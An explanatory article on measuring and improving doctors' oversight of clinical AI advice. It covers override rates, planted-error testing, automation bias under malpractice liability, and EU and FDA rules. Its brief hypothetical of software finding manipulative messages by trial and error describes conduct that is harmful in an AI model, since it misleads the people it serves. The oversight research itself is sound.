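The override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors reject, is the easiest of these figures to collect. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. Suppose two hospitals each record 1,000 recommendations, with these invented results:

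| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors rejected | 40 | 30 |
| Right recommendations that doctors rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors accepted | 0 | 170 |

Reviewing only the overrides would not expose the problem at Hospital B, because its doctors were right in 30 of their 40 overrides. The hospital also has to follow up some accepted recommendations. A random sample of 50 of these would contain about nine wrong ones at Hospital B and none at Hospital A.

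A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 10% to 4% over a year, the system may have improved, the doctors may have learned to stop rejecting good advice, or they may have stopped checking the recommendations. To help tell these explanations apart, the hospital can count the wrong recommendations in the follow-up sample and calculate the share that doctors accepted.

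### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors and its doctors follow 12 of them. The rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If the system advises on 2,000 patients a month and gives wrong advice on 5% of them, it makes 100 real errors. Assuming the doctors treat real errors like planted ones, they would follow between about 39 and 78 of those, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

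If the hospital plants five times as many errors, 100 in all, and doctors follow 60 of them, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, half its earlier width. Testing whether a new screen design has helped takes even more planted errors. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of errors doctors follow, the hospital needs about 97 planted errors before the change and 97 after.

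If this hospital plants one error in every 200 recommendations, it gets ten a month and needs ten months to reach 100. Several hospitals with the same system could reach 100 sooner by pooling their results. Even then, the figures describe the staff as a group. With 50 doctors, 100 planted errors average two each, far too few to judge any one doctor.

### Planting errors in live work

A hospital that tests doctors by planting errors in live work knowingly gives them wrong advice while a real patient waits. The best justification is that the system's own mistakes already reach patients, and nobody knows how many the doctors catch. But this justifies live tests only for what tests on old records can't reveal, mainly how doctors behave when they are busy and not expecting a test, so the hospital should start with old records.

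In some jobs the evaluator can avoid the risk to current patients. Radiologists often work through a queue of scans, so the hospital can add a past patient's scan with wrong advice attached. This takes a few minutes' work. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

A doctor with the patient in front of her needs a different safeguard. Suppose the planted advice recommends painkillers for a man who probably has a clot. As soon as she accepts or rejects it, the screen should show that this was a test and display the real advice. Waiting until she closes the record would be too late, because she may already have sent him home. If she leaves the screen without responding, or the software crashes, a colleague should get an alert. The hospital should not run these tests in emergencies.

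Doctors should agree to the tests in advance and know roughly how often they happen, but not when. Managers should not use the results for discipline. An ethics committee that includes patients should approve the plan, and the hospital should tell patients in general terms that it tests its systems this way.

The tests could also change how doctors treat the advice. Some may begin to reject correct recommendations, although one planted error in 200 raises the share of wrong advice only from 5% to about 5.5%. Others may come to depend on being corrected. After the software has stopped a doctor several times, she may assume the advice was right when it doesn't stop her. Doctors need to know that the software can correct only the errors it planted.

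### Workload and blame

Doctors may miss errors because they have no time to look for them. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review. If checking a recommendation takes five minutes, checking 30 a day takes two and a half hours. A hospital that doesn't set this time aside has in effect decided that its doctors will accept most advice unchecked. Hospitals should record how many patients each doctor was seeing when she missed a planted error, to tell whether the schedule was to blame.

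Fear of blame can also push doctors to agree with an AI system. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein and colleagues examined how people judge a doctor who overrides a system that turns out to be right. In the study, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged his brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

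Half of the jurors, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it. Her conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions. Among jurors told that she had looked once, 74.7% (106 of 142) decided that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those told that she had looked twice. The difference was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

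*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) reports that the figure for two readings was close to the figure when the radiologist used no AI. Earlier research found that jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist whose wrong conclusion matched the AI's. Together, these results give radiologists a reason to agree with the system even when they think it is wrong.

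Suppose she cares only about avoiding blame, that agreeing with a wrong AI and overriding a correct one would do equal harm, and that 50% of jurors (an invented figure) would fault her for agreeing with a wrong AI. If she reads the scan once, she is less likely to be blamed if she agrees whenever she thinks the AI has more than a 40% chance of being right. If she reads it twice, the threshold rises to 49%, close to the 50% she would use if she cared only about accuracy.

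The experiment measured jurors' opinions of an imaginary case, not how radiologists behave. The jurors answered online, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and argues about the verdict. The study also did not test whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses something. But recording a first judgement may help her in court and help the hospital monitor the system. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers think a second reading may take longer but should, in theory, reduce automation bias.

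A record of the doctor's first answers could also hurt her. If it shows that her first answer was right and that she dropped it for wrong advice, the patient's lawyer will want to see it. A hospital should therefore agree with its lawyers on who can see first answers before it asks doctors to record them. It can also make disagreeing with the system no more work than agreeing. Many systems may ask for a written reason only when the doctor overrides the advice, which favours accepting it. Asking for a reason on a random sample of acceptances would even this out.

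### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that score borrowers or decide who gets public benefits, and can include medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

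Knowing about automation bias gives little protection on its own. Skitka's students still followed wrong instructions after learning about it, and so did doctors with 20 hours of AI training in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that only puts a warning in the manual may not comply. Results from seeded checks are much better evidence of effective oversight than a list of staff who attended a course, though the article sets no minimum catch rate and prescribes no test. Responsibility is divided between the provider, which designs the screen, and the hospital, which decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour.

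These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that form part of a product.

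The Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can therefore apply even where nobody intended to manipulate anyone. For example, a company could break the law with a message that its software found by trial and error.

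The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may manipulate users in harmful ways. The Commission expects the chatbot's provider to take precautions before launch, such as safer design, technical safeguards and clear information for users. Companies that break the Act's ban on harmful manipulation face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the Act's bans narrowly.

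On a narrow reading of the law, the lawsuit warning that scares a doctor into ordering a needless ultrasound scan would probably be legal, because the scan does the patient little harm. A similar message that scared her into not ordering scans could be illegal, because an untreated clot can kill. A hospital that objects to both messages will have to forbid them in its contract with the vendor.

### The FDA's guidance

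In the United States, the main legal question is whether decision-support software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version only three weeks old. That one had replaced the guidance of 2022, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

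1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and single test results, or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

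The system for swollen calves might meet all four criteria if it used only the findings the doctor typed in and gave her a list of options. If it read the ultrasound images or advised patients directly, it would be a device. A single recommendation, such as "order a scan", normally fails the third criterion. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

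Automation bias matters for the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that people over-rely on software more when they have to act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. It therefore still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. For example, it would continue to regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but not one that estimates a patient's longer-term risk from the same kind of data. For software that supports less urgent decisions, it recommends telling doctors in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, and showing them which patient information is missing.

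JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that the 2026 revision removed automation bias and urgency from the discussion of whether software merely supports a professional. Both still count under the fourth criterion, but that criterion concerns what the doctor can review. It doesn't require evidence that she does so, although the FDA says some developers may need usability tests. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had to examine the sources behind each answer, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. Hospitals have the most reason to run their own checks on software that avoids regulation by meeting these criteria.

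### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Under the American rule, software faces less regulation because a professional can review its advice. Green's best-known criticism targets this kind of reasoning, though he wrote about governments' use of algorithms to help decide matters such as who receives benefits. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight required of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the official who had the final say, and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

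Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the idea, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and evaluate it, and the public would review and approve the plan democratically. He also wants evidence that any human oversight in the plan works.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people who miss many errors still catch some. The doctors who followed 12 of 20 planted errors stopped the other eight. A person can also listen to a patient or a benefits claimant and notice a fact that the system never received. Oversight is one of several EU requirements, and the European Commission lists it alongside risk management, data quality and transparency.

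These replies show that human oversight is worth having, but they don't answer Green's objection to approving a system because of it. An organisation can test how much it depends on oversight by asking whether the system would still be good enough if users accepted every recommendation. If so, any errors users catch are an added benefit. Otherwise, the organisation is relying on users to catch errors and needs to know how many they catch.

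A hospital could give the results to a committee that includes patients and has the power to switch the system off, since a public vote on every piece of hospital software would be impractical. The committee should decide before launch which results would lead it to switch the system off, because doing so becomes harder once the wards depend on it.
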